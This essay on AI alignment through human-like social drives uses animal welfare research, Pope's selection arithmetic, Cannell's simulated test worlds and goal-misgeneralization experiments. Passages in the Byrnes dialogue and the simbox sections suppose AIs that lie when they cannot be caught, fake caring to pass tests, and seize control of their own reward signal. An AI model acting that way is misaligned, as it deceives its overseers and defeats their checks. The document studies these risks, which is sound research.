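Pigs can't retaliate against people, and people don't expect to need their help. A far more capable AI might be in roughly the same position over people, so the treatment of animals is the closest human test of how social drives work when the other side has no power. It is also a clear example of how similar drives can lead people to care about different things, since some people care about the feelings of flies and others don't.

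### How much people differ

According to *More evidence suggests that vegetarianism is mostly due to genes* (Herzog, 2022), 39% of people in India are vegetarian or vegan, compared with 6% in the United States. The average American eats about 240 pounds of meat a year, and the average Indian eats 10.

Genes matter more within a single country. Laura Wesseldijk and colleagues found in a study of Dutch twins that genetic differences accounted for most of the variation in whether people avoided meat. The two results are compatible because heritability describes one population in one set of circumstances. Wesseldijk points out that an environment can completely counteract a highly heritable tendency.

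A rough calculation shows how. Suppose the inclination to avoid meat follows a bell curve with the same spread in both countries, and people give up meat when they pass a fixed threshold. For 6% of Americans to pass it, the threshold must be 1.55 standard deviations above the American average. For 39% of Indians to pass it, it must be only 0.28 above the Indian average. The difference is:

1.55 − 0.28 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations

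A culture can apparently move everyone that far while genes still largely determine who is more inclined to vegetarianism than their neighbours. Change over time supports this. The Vegetarian Resource Group estimated from surveys that 1% of Americans were vegetarian in 1994, and genes cannot have changed much since then.

Diet is a poor measure of concern for animals, though. Many Indian vegetarians follow religious custom, and some people simply dislike meat. In *Genetics of vegetarianism*, Yaseen, Barnes and colleagues (2023) compared the genes of 5,324 strict vegetarians in Britain with those of 329,455 other people. They found one variant that passed the usual test for significance, and only narrowly. They note that genes strongly influence taste and how the body handles food, so a gene for vegetarianism may have nothing to do with compassion.

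Psychologists have also measured concern directly. In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) asked 6,665 students at 41 universities to place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants, inside or outside a set of nested circles. Scores for each entity ranged from 3 in the innermost circle to 0 outside all the circles. The average total was 46 out of 90, with a standard deviation of 13.

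Only about 4% of the variance was between countries, less than for altruism in the survey by Falk and colleagues. By the formula used for twins, two random students would typically differ by about 18.7 points, and two from the same country by about 18.3. The samples probably understate cultural differences, because students everywhere tend to be young and fairly well off. The total score also doesn't show what people care about, so someone who cares a lot about animals and ignores foreigners can get the same score as someone who does the reverse.

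*Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined that difference in surveys of 7,443 students and about 640,000 members of the public. At least 25% of participants valued nature over humans, and about 35% valued humans over nature. National characteristics explained only 5 to 7% of the variance. Caring more about nature didn't consistently go with caring less about people, which suggests that the two kinds of concern need not compete. But the study compared attitudes, which people can hold without giving anything up, and the two concerns are more likely to compete when someone has to choose between them.

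### Children, dogs and very clever monkeys

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) told 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults that two boats were sinking and only one could be saved. One boat carried people, and the other carried dogs or pigs. Participants could choose which boat to save or say that they couldn't decide.

| Choice between one person and one animal | Children | Adults |
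|---|---|---|
| Save the person rather than a dog | 35% | 85% |
| Save the dog | 28% | 8% |
| Save the person rather than a pig | 57% | 93% |
| Save the pig | 18% | 3% |

When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, whereas 61% of the adults saved the person. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded children who chose ten plates over a person, so the children weren't just picking the bigger number. The answers were similar in a second, smaller study that asked what a man who always does the right thing would do, so the children weren't merely stating a fondness for dogs either.

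Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, but they drew different conclusions from them. The researchers found no clear change between the ages of five and nine, so they suspect that the strong adult preference for humans develops in adolescence, as young people absorb their society's view of animals. However, they didn't test adolescents. The children also came mostly from towns, where they are more likely to know pigs as cartoon characters than as a source of food.

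Children seem to draw finer distinctions as they grow. *The developmental origins of moral concern* reports that children's total concern for all kinds of beings did not increase with age, but older children were less likely to exclude a being altogether.

Adults might favour humans because humans are cleverer, or just because they are human. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations with a story about magical snow that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. All could feel pain and emotion equally. The participants were 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards, about half of them children aged six to ten. In the table, −1 means everyone saved the person and +1 means everyone saved the monkey.

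| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or less clever monkey | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Less clever person or clever monkey | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any person | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults clearly favoured the person even when the monkey was just as intelligent, so species itself mattered to them. Intelligence mattered too. When the monkey was more intelligent than any human, adults' preference for the person nearly vanished, and children tended to save the monkey.

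These are hypothetical choices in two Western countries, but they suggest a problem for anyone who wants an AI to pick up adult moral attitudes. Adults give extra weight to their own kind and to more intelligent beings. If AIs more intelligent than people did the same and regarded each other as their own kind, they would give people less weight for both reasons.

### How the moral circle gets its edge

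A person's moral circle, as philosophers call it, is the set of beings whose welfare that person cares about. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes attributes which beings it includes to the innate detectors that started Tom's concern for Ana. Those detectors respond to signs such as faces, voices and movement, which explains why, in the clear cases, the circle includes sisters but not bacteria.

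Many animals fall in between, and people's concern for them can change. A bee hardly has a face, unlike a dog, but Byrnes describes people who regard bees as little machines until they read a blog post or their friends start to care about bees, and then they care too. People can also stop caring. Byrnes thinks they continually make a half-conscious choice between feeling for someone and shutting them out, and tend to choose whichever feels better.

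Research on meat eating fits this last idea. People who enjoy meat have a reason not to think too hard about the animals it comes from. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes earlier findings that adults who object to harming animals play down the intelligence and feelings of farmed animals, and call the ranking of animals "natural". McGuire, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *The development of humans' moral views of other animals*, also link adults' human-centred judgements to the use of animals as a resource.

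Culture also affects beliefs about animal minds, within limits. Neldner (2026) and others questioned children and adults in a range of societies. People generally agreed that animals have thoughts and feelings, and everywhere denied that animals think as humans do. Their answers varied more on whether animals have human-like feelings. Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors* summarises a survey in which Westerners were more likely than people in Eastern countries to believe that animals feel pain and emotions.

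Denial can't be the whole explanation, though, since the adults in the boat experiment rated animal minds about as highly as the children did. Many people apparently know that pigs suffer but still eat pork.

Byrnes fears two opposite errors in an AI with drives like these. It might be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria. Or it might care about too many things and spend resources that could have helped humans on the "welfare" of teddy bears. The first error is plainly worse, but the second could also lead to deaths if the AI ever had to choose between humans and other things it cared about, as the children did between one person and a boatload of dogs.

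Reducing the number of people a detector misses tends to increase the number of things it mistakes for people, and vice versa. A detector that responds to anything with two eyes and a voice will detect nearly every human, but also respond to dolls and cartoon characters. A stricter detector will ignore the dolls but may miss people the AI encounters only as names in a database.

Designers have an advantage over evolution here. Byrnes suggests using ordinary machine learning to build the detectors, and is sure that good enough ones already exist for human speech. His instinct is to tune the AI to people and not to animals. Animals would then be treated well to the extent that people wanted it, and he thinks people mostly want it when it requires no sacrifice. Under that condition, pigs would be treated roughly as they are now.

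If the tuning worked, the AI would care about people the way we care about family, and the way humans treat pigs would be a less alarming precedent. But the detectors only start the process of forming values. An AI that found people useful as a resource, or found them in its way, might also find it more comfortable not to think about what they felt.

### Does decency depend on equal power?

Critics of the human-like approach think there is a more basic problem than detection. In an online debate with Pope and Turner, one critic argued that people are decent to each other partly because they have roughly similar power, and that they aren't very decent to animals because they don't need to be. The critic would not expect much of a person who had held total power since birth and had learned that destroying the opposition solves any conflict. One of the defenders agreed that such a person would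 probably turn out badly.

The critic also offered a mechanism. Strong, healthy people often support rules that protect the weak because they could fall ill and become weak themselves. Suppose a rule costs a strong person 1 unit and is worth 30 to a weak one. If someone has a 5% chance of becoming weak, the rule is worth:

0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1 = +0.55

With a chance of 1%, the rule is worth −0.69, so a selfish person would oppose it. People who have lived under such rules may come to believe sincerely that everyone has equal worth and extend that belief to beings that were never strong. An AI that was sure to stay strong would have no selfish reason to adopt the rule in the first place.

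One defender offered vegans as a counterexample, since they gain nothing from the animals they spare. Another offered parents, who have enormous power over small children and usually love them. The vegan in the debate felt that animals matter as much as human children do, and suspected that this feeling came from parental instincts. People who call themselves "cat moms" may feel something similar. If so, a drive that evolved for the care of babies now extends to cats and calves, and AI designers might learn how that happened.

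To give an AI something like parental care, a designer would need to copy the mechanism that produces such care, but not the evolutionary history behind it. Engineers similarly built aircraft without breeding birds. This is a reply to sceptics who say that parents love their children because evolution favoured it, and that no such pressure will act on an AI.

Pope took up the same comparison, noting that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles that keep birds in the air also work for machines that lift far more. He argued that researchers need to know exactly why some people come to care about animals before they can say whether the same process could make an AI care about people. Turner added that the critic was reasoning by analogy, inferring that an AI would neglect the weak from the fact that some humans do.

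That is a fair point about the critic's argument, but it also applies to the defenders' examples. Vegans and loving parents show that a mind with human drives can care for the powerless, but not how to produce that care reliably. Parental love is also selective, and many parents who are devoted to their children feed them chicken.

Vegans are the more useful example because animals can't reward or punish them. Other people can, though, and someone who came to care about bees because their friends did may keep caring partly because those friends approve. An AI whose concern for humans depended on its peers' approval would be safe only as long as those peers cared about humans.

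### Byrnes's argument with himself

Byrnes was undecided about this problem for a long time, and he presents it as a dialogue between his own pessimistic and optimistic sides. It concerns two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward (pleasure at a friend's pleasure) and Approval Reward (pleasure at being well thought of).

The pessimist starts from the theory that much human behaviour is a pursuit of prestige. A superintelligent AI that wanted admiration could get more of it by brainwashing people than by deserving it. Such an AI might not be honest either. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A sufficiently powerful AI could devise lies with no plausible chance of being caught, and then nothing would stop it from telling them.

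The optimist answers that approval also produces motives that don't aim at getting anything. People may try to act in ways that would look good to Jesus or to a cartoon character, though nobody tries to brainwash the cartoon character into approving of them.

The pessimist grants that this may be so, but says such motives may need occasional contact with real people who could catch you. People do become unstable or behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is debatable because Lee's government detained opponents without trial, and he still had to win elections. The optimist also suggests that if humans do need such contact, the need may depend on some setting in the brain that designers could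 change, but the pessimist doubts this.

The optimist's best argument comes from a closer look at the honesty example. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public when he's confident he's right. If he simply feared disapproval, he would worry more about the public disagreement than about the lie. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and dreads failing by that standard even in private.

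The distinction matters for safety because an AI that is only afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a plan that can escape detection, while one that takes pride in honesty has a reason to refuse even that plan.

Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but that "it's not automatic" and happens only in a certain kind of setup. His main evidence is introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most people and more scrupulous than average about honesty. The German dice test gives him a little outside support, since many of the children told the truth when lying would have benefited them and nobody could have caught them. The test can't show whether they were honest out of pride or because they vaguely sensed that adults find things out.

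The stakes in that test were also small. With animals, people choose several times a day between their own convenience and the animals' welfare, and most choose convenience. These people have working social drives, unlike people with psychopathy. They dislike cruelty, and many adore their dogs. An AI that copied the typical person's attitude to weaker beings, even perfectly, would therefore be frightening to put in charge of humans. Designers would have to model the AI on the minority whose concern holds up when it is inconvenient, and they would first have to find out what makes those people different.

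## Choosing the most caring out of many: Pope's argument and Cannell's simulated worlds

Quintin Pope's 2022 argument, made in the same online debate about power and animals, centers on the minority who keep caring when it is inconvenient. Pope accepted that people "vary wildly" in how much they care about one another and about weaker beings, but he saw this as a reason for optimism, while others saw it as a sign that human values are too unreliable to learn from. He argued that if ordinary differences between people already produce some extremely caring ones, then something in the process controls how caring a person becomes, and designers might be able to adjust it to produce even more caring. If there were no room for improvement, he argued, people would hardly differ.

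### Ten bits of selection

Pope measured the room for improvement in bits. One bit of selection halves the number of candidates. Someone who starts with 1,000 people and repeatedly keeps the more caring half will have one person left after about ten rounds:

log₂(1000) ≈ 10 bits

Picking out the most caring person in a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, far fewer than the adjustments made in training an AI.

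Bits measure how selective the choice is, not how caring the winner is. If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,000 people will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. But nobody can observe caring directly, so in practice someone has to choose by a test, and the formula becomes:

expected gain = accuracy of the test × lead of the top scorer × spread

Accuracy here is the correlation between test scores and real caring. The lead is how many standard deviations the top score is above the average, and the spread is the standard deviation of real caring. The table gives the gain in standard deviations.

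| Candidates | Bits of selection | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with a test that correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

With the weaker test, the winner out of 1,000 has about a 3% chance of being less caring than average. Going from a thousand candidates to a million increases the gain from selection by only half, whereas making the test twice as accurate doubles it.

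The formula also counts against the objection. The gain is proportional to the spread, so a wide spread helps anyone who can choose among the results, although it hurts anyone who has to accept whatever the process produces.

Pope used selection to show how far the results of value formation can shift, not to propose putting the most caring person in charge. He wanted researchers to find the causes of that shift and strengthen them. That step is less certain than the arithmetic of selection, because human variation shows that the causes work within the human range, but not that they keep working beyond it. Someone who reacts strongly to others' distress may be kinder than most, but someone who finds it unbearable may learn to look away. A designer who made the same reaction much stronger in an AI could end up with one that avoids thinking about suffering.

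### Copying the cause, the history or the mind

Designers who found an unusually caring mind could try to copy what made it caring, such as a strong reaction to other people's pain. They could give other minds the same upbringing. Or they could copy the finished mind itself, which is possible with an AI but not with a person.

Copying the causes and history that produced an unusually caring person loses much of the gain from selecting that person. Suppose the most caring person in a thousand, about 3.2 standard deviations above average, has an identical twin raised in the same home, and such twins correlate at 0.5 in how caring they are. The twin shares the genes and most of the upbringing, but our best guess for the twin is 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the test used to pick the first twin also correlates at 0.5 with real caring, the best guess for the second falls to 0.8. The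 rest of the first twin's apparent advantage came from test error and unrepeatable accidents.

An AI's designers could lose even more this way. If they have already fixed the reward function and the data, training runs differ only by chance, so a new run would on average be no better than the old ones. Copying the trained network keeps all its traits, including those that arose by chance. Chance differences between runs then do no harm, because the designers release only the network they chose.

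This is a serious answer to the worry that designers can't predict what an AI will come to value. They don't need to predict it if they can recognise a good result, but the approach then depends entirely on their ability to do so.

### Worlds built as tests

Jacob Cannell, who wrote about AI and neuroscience while running a start-up, described how such a search might work in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). The title's first words form the acronym LOVE. A simulation sandbox, which Cannell shortens to "simbox", is a closed virtual world in which AI agents are born, grow up and die.

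The agents start out selfish. Their first drive is empowerment, roughly the wish to keep as many future options open as possible, which encourages them to explore and practise before they have any other goal. As they learn to predict their neighbours, they also model what those neighbours want. A simple built-in detector then locates these models and connects them to the agent's own goals, much as a gosling's crude detector becomes tied to one particular goose. By adulthood, an agent should want others to get what they value, or at least to have the power to get it. The timing matters because an agent that turns altruistic too early may not learn enough, while one that turns too late may already be powerful and selfish.

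Cannell cites early evidence from Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, who showed that agents in simple environments can learn altruistic behaviour by trying to increase another agent's options. Cannell thinks the main difficulty is finding another agent's wishes inside a complex learned model of the world, which these agents did not have to do.

The simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might resemble the game Minecraft, and eventually they might be whole fantasy worlds in which magic replaces technology. Agents there could discover the equivalent of nuclear weapons without learning anything about real ones. Panels of human judges would score how the agents treat one another, and could inspect the agents' thoughts and memories. The agents would never see the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges.

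In the most ambitious test, agents compete until one of them gains supreme power. The winner can then either give up its own life to revive all the others and empower them permanently, or rule forever while they stay dead. Cannell would also copy the losers out of several such worlds and ask which winner's world they would like to live in. This resembles Turner's idea of asking how one agent would rate the outcome if another had its way, except that here the agents could see the outcome before answering.

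Cannell isn't troubled that human brains sometimes turn out badly. He compares this to a broken laptop, which doesn't prove that computers can't work. He wants to match "our most altruistic exemplars" rather than the average person. The comparison is fair but limited, because a broken laptop usually shows its faults when someone switches it on, while a callous mind may not.

The number of candidates may also be smaller than it looks. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a cluster of 1,000 graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents at human speed, but only if they shared most of their memories and skills. He warned that too much sharing would produce a hive mind. If sharing removed three-quarters of the variance in the agents' values, their standard deviation would halve, and so would the gain from choosing the best.

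### Caring agents and good actors

The gains in the table assume that errors in the test are random, so that a callous candidate is as likely to score too low as too high. But charming, callous people can work out what an examiner wants and supply it, which makes them more likely to score too high.

Suppose that 12 of 1,000 candidates lack concern for others, in line with the 1.2% rate of psychopathy, and that all 12 can fake it perfectly. The designers set a demanding test, which all 12 pass but only about 10 of the other 988 do (1%). A designer who then picks at random from the 22 who passed has a 55% chance of choosing a faker, compared with 1.2% when picking at random from all 1,000. A demanding test can therefore make the choice much worse if the worst candidates are the best at passing it.

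*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) gives a reason to expect this problem. Byrnes thinks that a thousand different reward functions could give brain-like AIs a thousand wildly different sets of desires, and that the AIs might still all behave alike for a while. Staying alive, gaining allies and keeping a good reputation usually help an agent, whatever it ultimately wants.

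Cannell's main defence is to keep his agents from knowing that they are being tested. They would grow up in a low-tech world without the words "computer" or "simulation", and would have no more reason to suspect a test than a villager in 400 BCE. One reader objected that an advanced AI could easily guess that it was a computation inside another computation. Cannell thinks a brilliant mind raised in such a village would at best become another Plato, because what a mind can work out depends heavily on what it has had a chance to learn.

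Cannell is more worried about religion. An agent that expects a god to judge it has a selfish reason to be good, so its good behaviour reveals little about its motives. People have repeatedly invented divine judgement. He suggests giving agents something like Confucianism, which has little interest in an afterlife, or a religion that judges them on matters unrelated to kindness. The Aztecs, for example, believed that people who drowned or were killed by lightning went to a special paradise.

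This defence cannot be used with today's leading language models, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing, including descriptions of simulations and safety tests. Cannell's agents would have to learn without that writing. A commenter on his proposal doubted that this was practical, because human text contains thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and training an agent from scratch in a simulated world would take far more computing power. Cannell replied that a multiplayer version of Minecraft might already be rich enough, and that agents could learn language from one another.

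Even an agent that suspects nothing might be kind only because it needs its neighbours. The final choice is a good test of this, since the winner no longer needs anyone. It also tests the agents who matter most, the ones able to win a contest for power. But each simulated history produces only one such choice, and rare failures are hard to rule out. If every winner in n independent trials chooses well, designers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n:

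300 good choices: failure rate below 1%

30,000 good choices: failure rate below 0.01%

The judges might need fewer trials if they can read the agents' minds. Cannell hopes that agents will have an inner monologue that the judges can follow. Byrnes likes the idea but doesn't think it guarantees much. His own inner monologue is full of made-up terms that mean something only to him, and the same words can accompany very different thoughts. Cannell admits that inspecting every important decision in detail may take too many resources, so he wants worlds in which behaviour alone is informative.

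### Is the best human good enough?

Selecting the most caring candidate can improve on a good process but can't be relied on to make up for a bad one, because it only compares candidates with each other. Suppose a design mistake shifts the whole population two standard deviations towards callousness. Choosing the top scorer out of 1,000, using a test that correlates at 0.5 with how caring they are, recovers only 1.6 standard deviations. The winner would then probably be slightly less caring than an ordinary person.

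The most caring people also differ in what they care about. One might devote a lifetime to the poor, another to animals and a third to saving souls. A panel of judges might give all three top marks, yet each of the three could use supreme power very differently. If designers only need to avoid disaster, these differences may not matter much. But nobody has seen what such people would do with far more power than any human has ever had.

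Cannell tries to avoid the problem of choosing between values by having the AI increase people's empowerment. An AI that gives people more options doesn't need a detailed list of what they want. Byrnes objects that people gather money, skills and influence to spend them on things like love, beauty and fun. An AI that always wanted people to have more options later would never want them to spend what they had. It might even try to change them so that they cared only about gaining power. It could, for example, replace friendship with a system of automatic contracts that coordinated people better, and remove the feelings that friendship involves.

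Cannell replied that designers could set a date, because an AI that aimed to maximise human empowerment in 2048 would not mind how people used their power in 2049. He would also give the AI a learned model of what people want in the short term. Byrnes agreed that a fixed date would avoid this problem, but he would still prefer an AI that wants people to flourish and gives them power for that reason. In the comments on his proposal, Cannell conceded that an AI devoted to empowerment might keep people alive and wealthy without caring about their suffering as much as they would like. Such an AI could do well in the final choice, where the generous option is to give everyone life and power, and still lack the kind of concern Tom had for Ana.

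### From the test world to the real one

The agents' ignorance makes a simbox a good test, but it also makes the simbox unlike the world in which the AI will eventually work. Byrnes considers this the main weakness of relying on trial and error. The same training method could produce caring agents in a world without computers and uncaring ones in a world with them, and he calls moving from one to the other "fraught with danger". Another participant in the debate about power gave an example of good behaviour stopping when circumstances change. An AI that runs a company and gets its reward from the share price will make the company more valuable while the AI is weak. Once the AI is powerful enough, it can seize control of the price display instead.

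Cannell replies that people born in 2000 are about as well aligned with one another as people born in the year 0, although the two groups grow up with very different knowledge. He argues that any method worth using on AI should be at least that robust. This is a reasonable reply about knowledge but a less convincing one about power, because people in both periods lived among others of roughly equal strength. Richer Orma herders were more generous in one game but not in another, which is also a reason for caution.

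If caring in the simbox correlates at 0.6 with caring in reality, for example, and the test correlates at 0.5 with caring in the simbox, much of the advantage of the best of 1,000 disappears:

3.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 1.0 standard deviation

This assumes that the test is related to real-world caring only through caring in the simbox. The result is still a worthwhile improvement, but it falls far short of the most caring person in a thousand.

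Byrnes nevertheless thinks simbox testing is an excellent idea, and wants researchers to start building the tools now. Designers could use a simbox to check strong theoretical reasons for expecting an AI to be caring, or they could try one thing after another and keep whatever passes. He trusts the first approach much more, because designers who understand how a method could fail can build worlds that provoke those failures. Cannell replied that theory would be ideal, but that most progress in deep learning has come from tinkering. Byrnes thought Cannell was underrating his own theoretical work, since his plan already includes specific ideas about how agents become altruistic and what could go wrong.

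Supporters have also tended to value the testing more than the rest of the plan. In *Blog post review* (2022), Bayesian Investor found the proposal potentially important but poorly organised, with the best ideas near the end. In a later comment on *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, the proposal's better-known title, a reviewer called simboxes a valuable guide to testing AI safely even if everything else in the proposal is wrong.

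It is hard to decide what designers should take out of the simbox. Pope's argument is strongest if they can copy the finished mind, but a mind from a world of magic would be of little use until it had learned about computers, modern society and the fact that its whole life had been a test. Nobody can be sure whether it would still be kind after learning all this. Cannell mostly plans to compare designs rather than individuals, and then to train the winning design again in the real world.

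That avoids the shock, but it gives up the main advantage of copying. As Byrnes pointed out, the designers would again need a detector that can connect the AI's goals to other people's interests, this time with real people. Cannell suggested modelling it on the brain's own empathy system, or extracting the relevant circuits from an agent that had already learned to understand others. Either way, the designers would release a new AI whose development no judge had watched. If chance has a large effect on what each run comes to value, the caring agents in the simbox would be poor evidence of what the new AI values.

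## Trained networks: how much learned goals vary under one recipe

Researchers can train the same network a hundred times and change only the random seed, which nobody could do with a child. They keep the recipe (the reward function, the learning method and the source of the training data) fixed, so any differences in the networks' learned goals are variation that a designer using that recipe would still face. Today's networks are the only learners on which anyone can run this experiment, though they aren't brains.

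### One make of car

On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky pictured the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He said people are the same make and model of car with the same engine, "just all painted slightly different colors". On this view, the human diversity in the objection is superficial, and an AI built by other means could be almost anywhere in the sphere.

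Pope replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He thinks the size of the space of possible minds is misleading, because few learning processes produce powerful minds, and those few are similar. The brain and today's language models both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement to direct what they have learned. Pope thinks minds can't differ much once designers have chosen the learning process and the data. He expects the data to matter more than the details of the learning process, and most AI developers train on the same body of human writing. Human lives differ more than those datasets do, so people may be spread quite widely among the minds that anyone could build soon.

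He cites two technical results. In one, researchers joined parts of networks from different training runs, and the combined network worked without retraining. In the other, researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 parameters, although the network had nearly 30 million. Both results suggest that similar training produces similar internal workings. They are much weaker evidence about goals, since two chess players can see the board in the same way and still play for opposite sides.

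Yudkowsky and Pope are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky compares people with all the minds that could exist, while Pope compares the minds that similar training produces. If Yudkowsky is right, the main danger for a human-like AI is a mistake in copying the design that humans share. Pope's view implies that AIs made with one recipe would differ less than people do. Neither view implies that a fixed recipe gives very different results each time.

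Yudkowsky and Pope also disagree about how precise the process has to be. Yudkowsky's test case is an AI that duplicates a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope answers that no upbringing could give a person that single goal, and that a method that could instill it would have to work quite differently from how people form values. He would rather not abandon the one process known to produce values compatible with ours.

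### The ice cream argument

Yudkowsky also uses ice cream to show how training can go wrong. People evolved to want foods such as honey and gazelle meat. Then they invented ice cream, which suits human taste buds better than anything in the environment where they evolved. An AI might likewise end up wanting something its designers never had in mind.

In Pope's account, evolution favoured reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt. When someone eats ice cream, these circuits respond, and that person becomes more inclined to seek it again. The preference forms only because eating ice cream brings a reward, so Pope's lesson is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this isn't easy, because designers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

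Pope adds that evolution shapes the genome, and each person then learns values afresh. People in the Stone Age and people today are therefore like two sets of training runs on different data, so the ice cream example doesn't show a single trained system changing its behaviour in a new environment. He expects two such sets to differ more than one trained system does when it moves between environments, so comparisons with evolution make AI look less predictable than it is.

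This explains ice cream well, but the advice is incomplete. A designer can reward only good actions and still teach the wrong goal if those actions always coincide with something else.

### Agents that went to the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The mouse got a reward only for reaching the cheese, which during training was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went skilfully to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

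The reward function had no error. But every reward for reaching the cheese also rewarded reaching the corner, so the rewards could not determine which of the two the mouse would learn to seek.

The researchers saw a similar result in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated that experiment with other training layouts. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Alex Turner supervised, examined a mouse whose cheese had varied a little in position during training. The table shows how the layout affected what the agents sought.

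| Game | Where the reward lay in training | What the agent did when the reward moved |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Always in the top-right corner | Went to the corner and ignored the cheese |
| Maze | Anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares | Reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes that forced a choice |
| CoinRun | Always at the right-hand end | Ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
| CoinRun | At a random place in 2% of levels | Went for the coin much more often |
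| CoinRun | Anywhere in the last 20% of the level | Went for the coin wherever it was |

A little variety can therefore make a large difference, though not in every game. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region that held the cheese was quite large.

The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied had no single goal. It was more likely to choose the cheese when it was nearby, and three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even when the number of steps to the cheese stayed the same, as if seeing nearby cheese triggered the pursuit. This fits shard theory's picture of context-triggered values. The researchers also found eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese. They could often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing one of the 32,768 numbers in the network's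 internal activity. Designers may therefore be able to adjust some goals this way after training, which parents can't do with their children.

Agents can also come to value the means more than the end. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. People do something similar when they save for a purpose and then cannot stop saving.

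The main results held across several random seeds. A recipe can reliably produce the wrong goal, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the learned values are good.

### A caregiver who leaves

The agents in these tests had stopped learning before the reward moved. A brain-like AI would keep learning, so its designers also need to know what happens to a value when the reward that produced it stops.

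Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a simple model of this. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles and a green square. Each step forward costs 0.045 points. A simulated caregiver gives 0.4 points when the agent reaches the square, and leaves after 6,000 rounds. If the square is five steps away, and we ignore the small discount for delay, the trip is worth:

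with the caregiver: 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = +0.175

without the caregiver: −5 × 0.045 = −0.225

An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped reaching the square once the caregiver was gone, like the daughter in Byrnes's account of parenting, who stops tidying her room when nobody praises her for it.

The researchers then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the predictions took the place of the rewards:

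total reward = reward from the environment + caregiver's reward (while present) or predicted reward (while absent)

This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it also used the predictions to learn on grids with five, and did better than an agent that had stopped learning. Its results did not differ significantly from those of an agent that still received the real rewards.

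Another version tested helping. A boulder blocked a second agent's path, and the caregiver rewarded the learner when the second agent reached its goal. After the caregiver left, a learner with the internal model kept moving boulders out of the way, while one without it stopped helping.

The method failed when the upbringing was too short. When the researchers trained the internal model on one-twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned high predicted reward without reaching the square. An agent with an inaccurate model of its caregiver's values can do worse the harder it pursues the reward that model predicts. In the main experiments, each doubling of the data had cut the model's error about tenfold. If that pattern held over the whole range, one-twelfth of the data would make the error several thousand times larger.

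Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out another way a learner could pick up the wrong goal. A caregiver might naturally praise the learner at the moment it moves the boulder. A simple learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal, just as the agents in the chest game learned to seek keys.

The experiment shows how a value could outlast the reward that produced it, but not whether human values last this way. The internal model learned only from the caregiver, so nothing could correct it afterwards, whereas Byrnes thinks people's innate drives gradually undo lessons that those drives don't support. The helpful agent also had no sympathy for the one it helped. It had learned to predict approval, so its helpfulness is closer to Byrnes's Approval Reward than to Tom's concern for Ana.

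### A thousand agents with different seeds

A few runs can show what a recipe usually produces, but finding rare results takes many more. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 maze agents. They started from another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to seek a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggested it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

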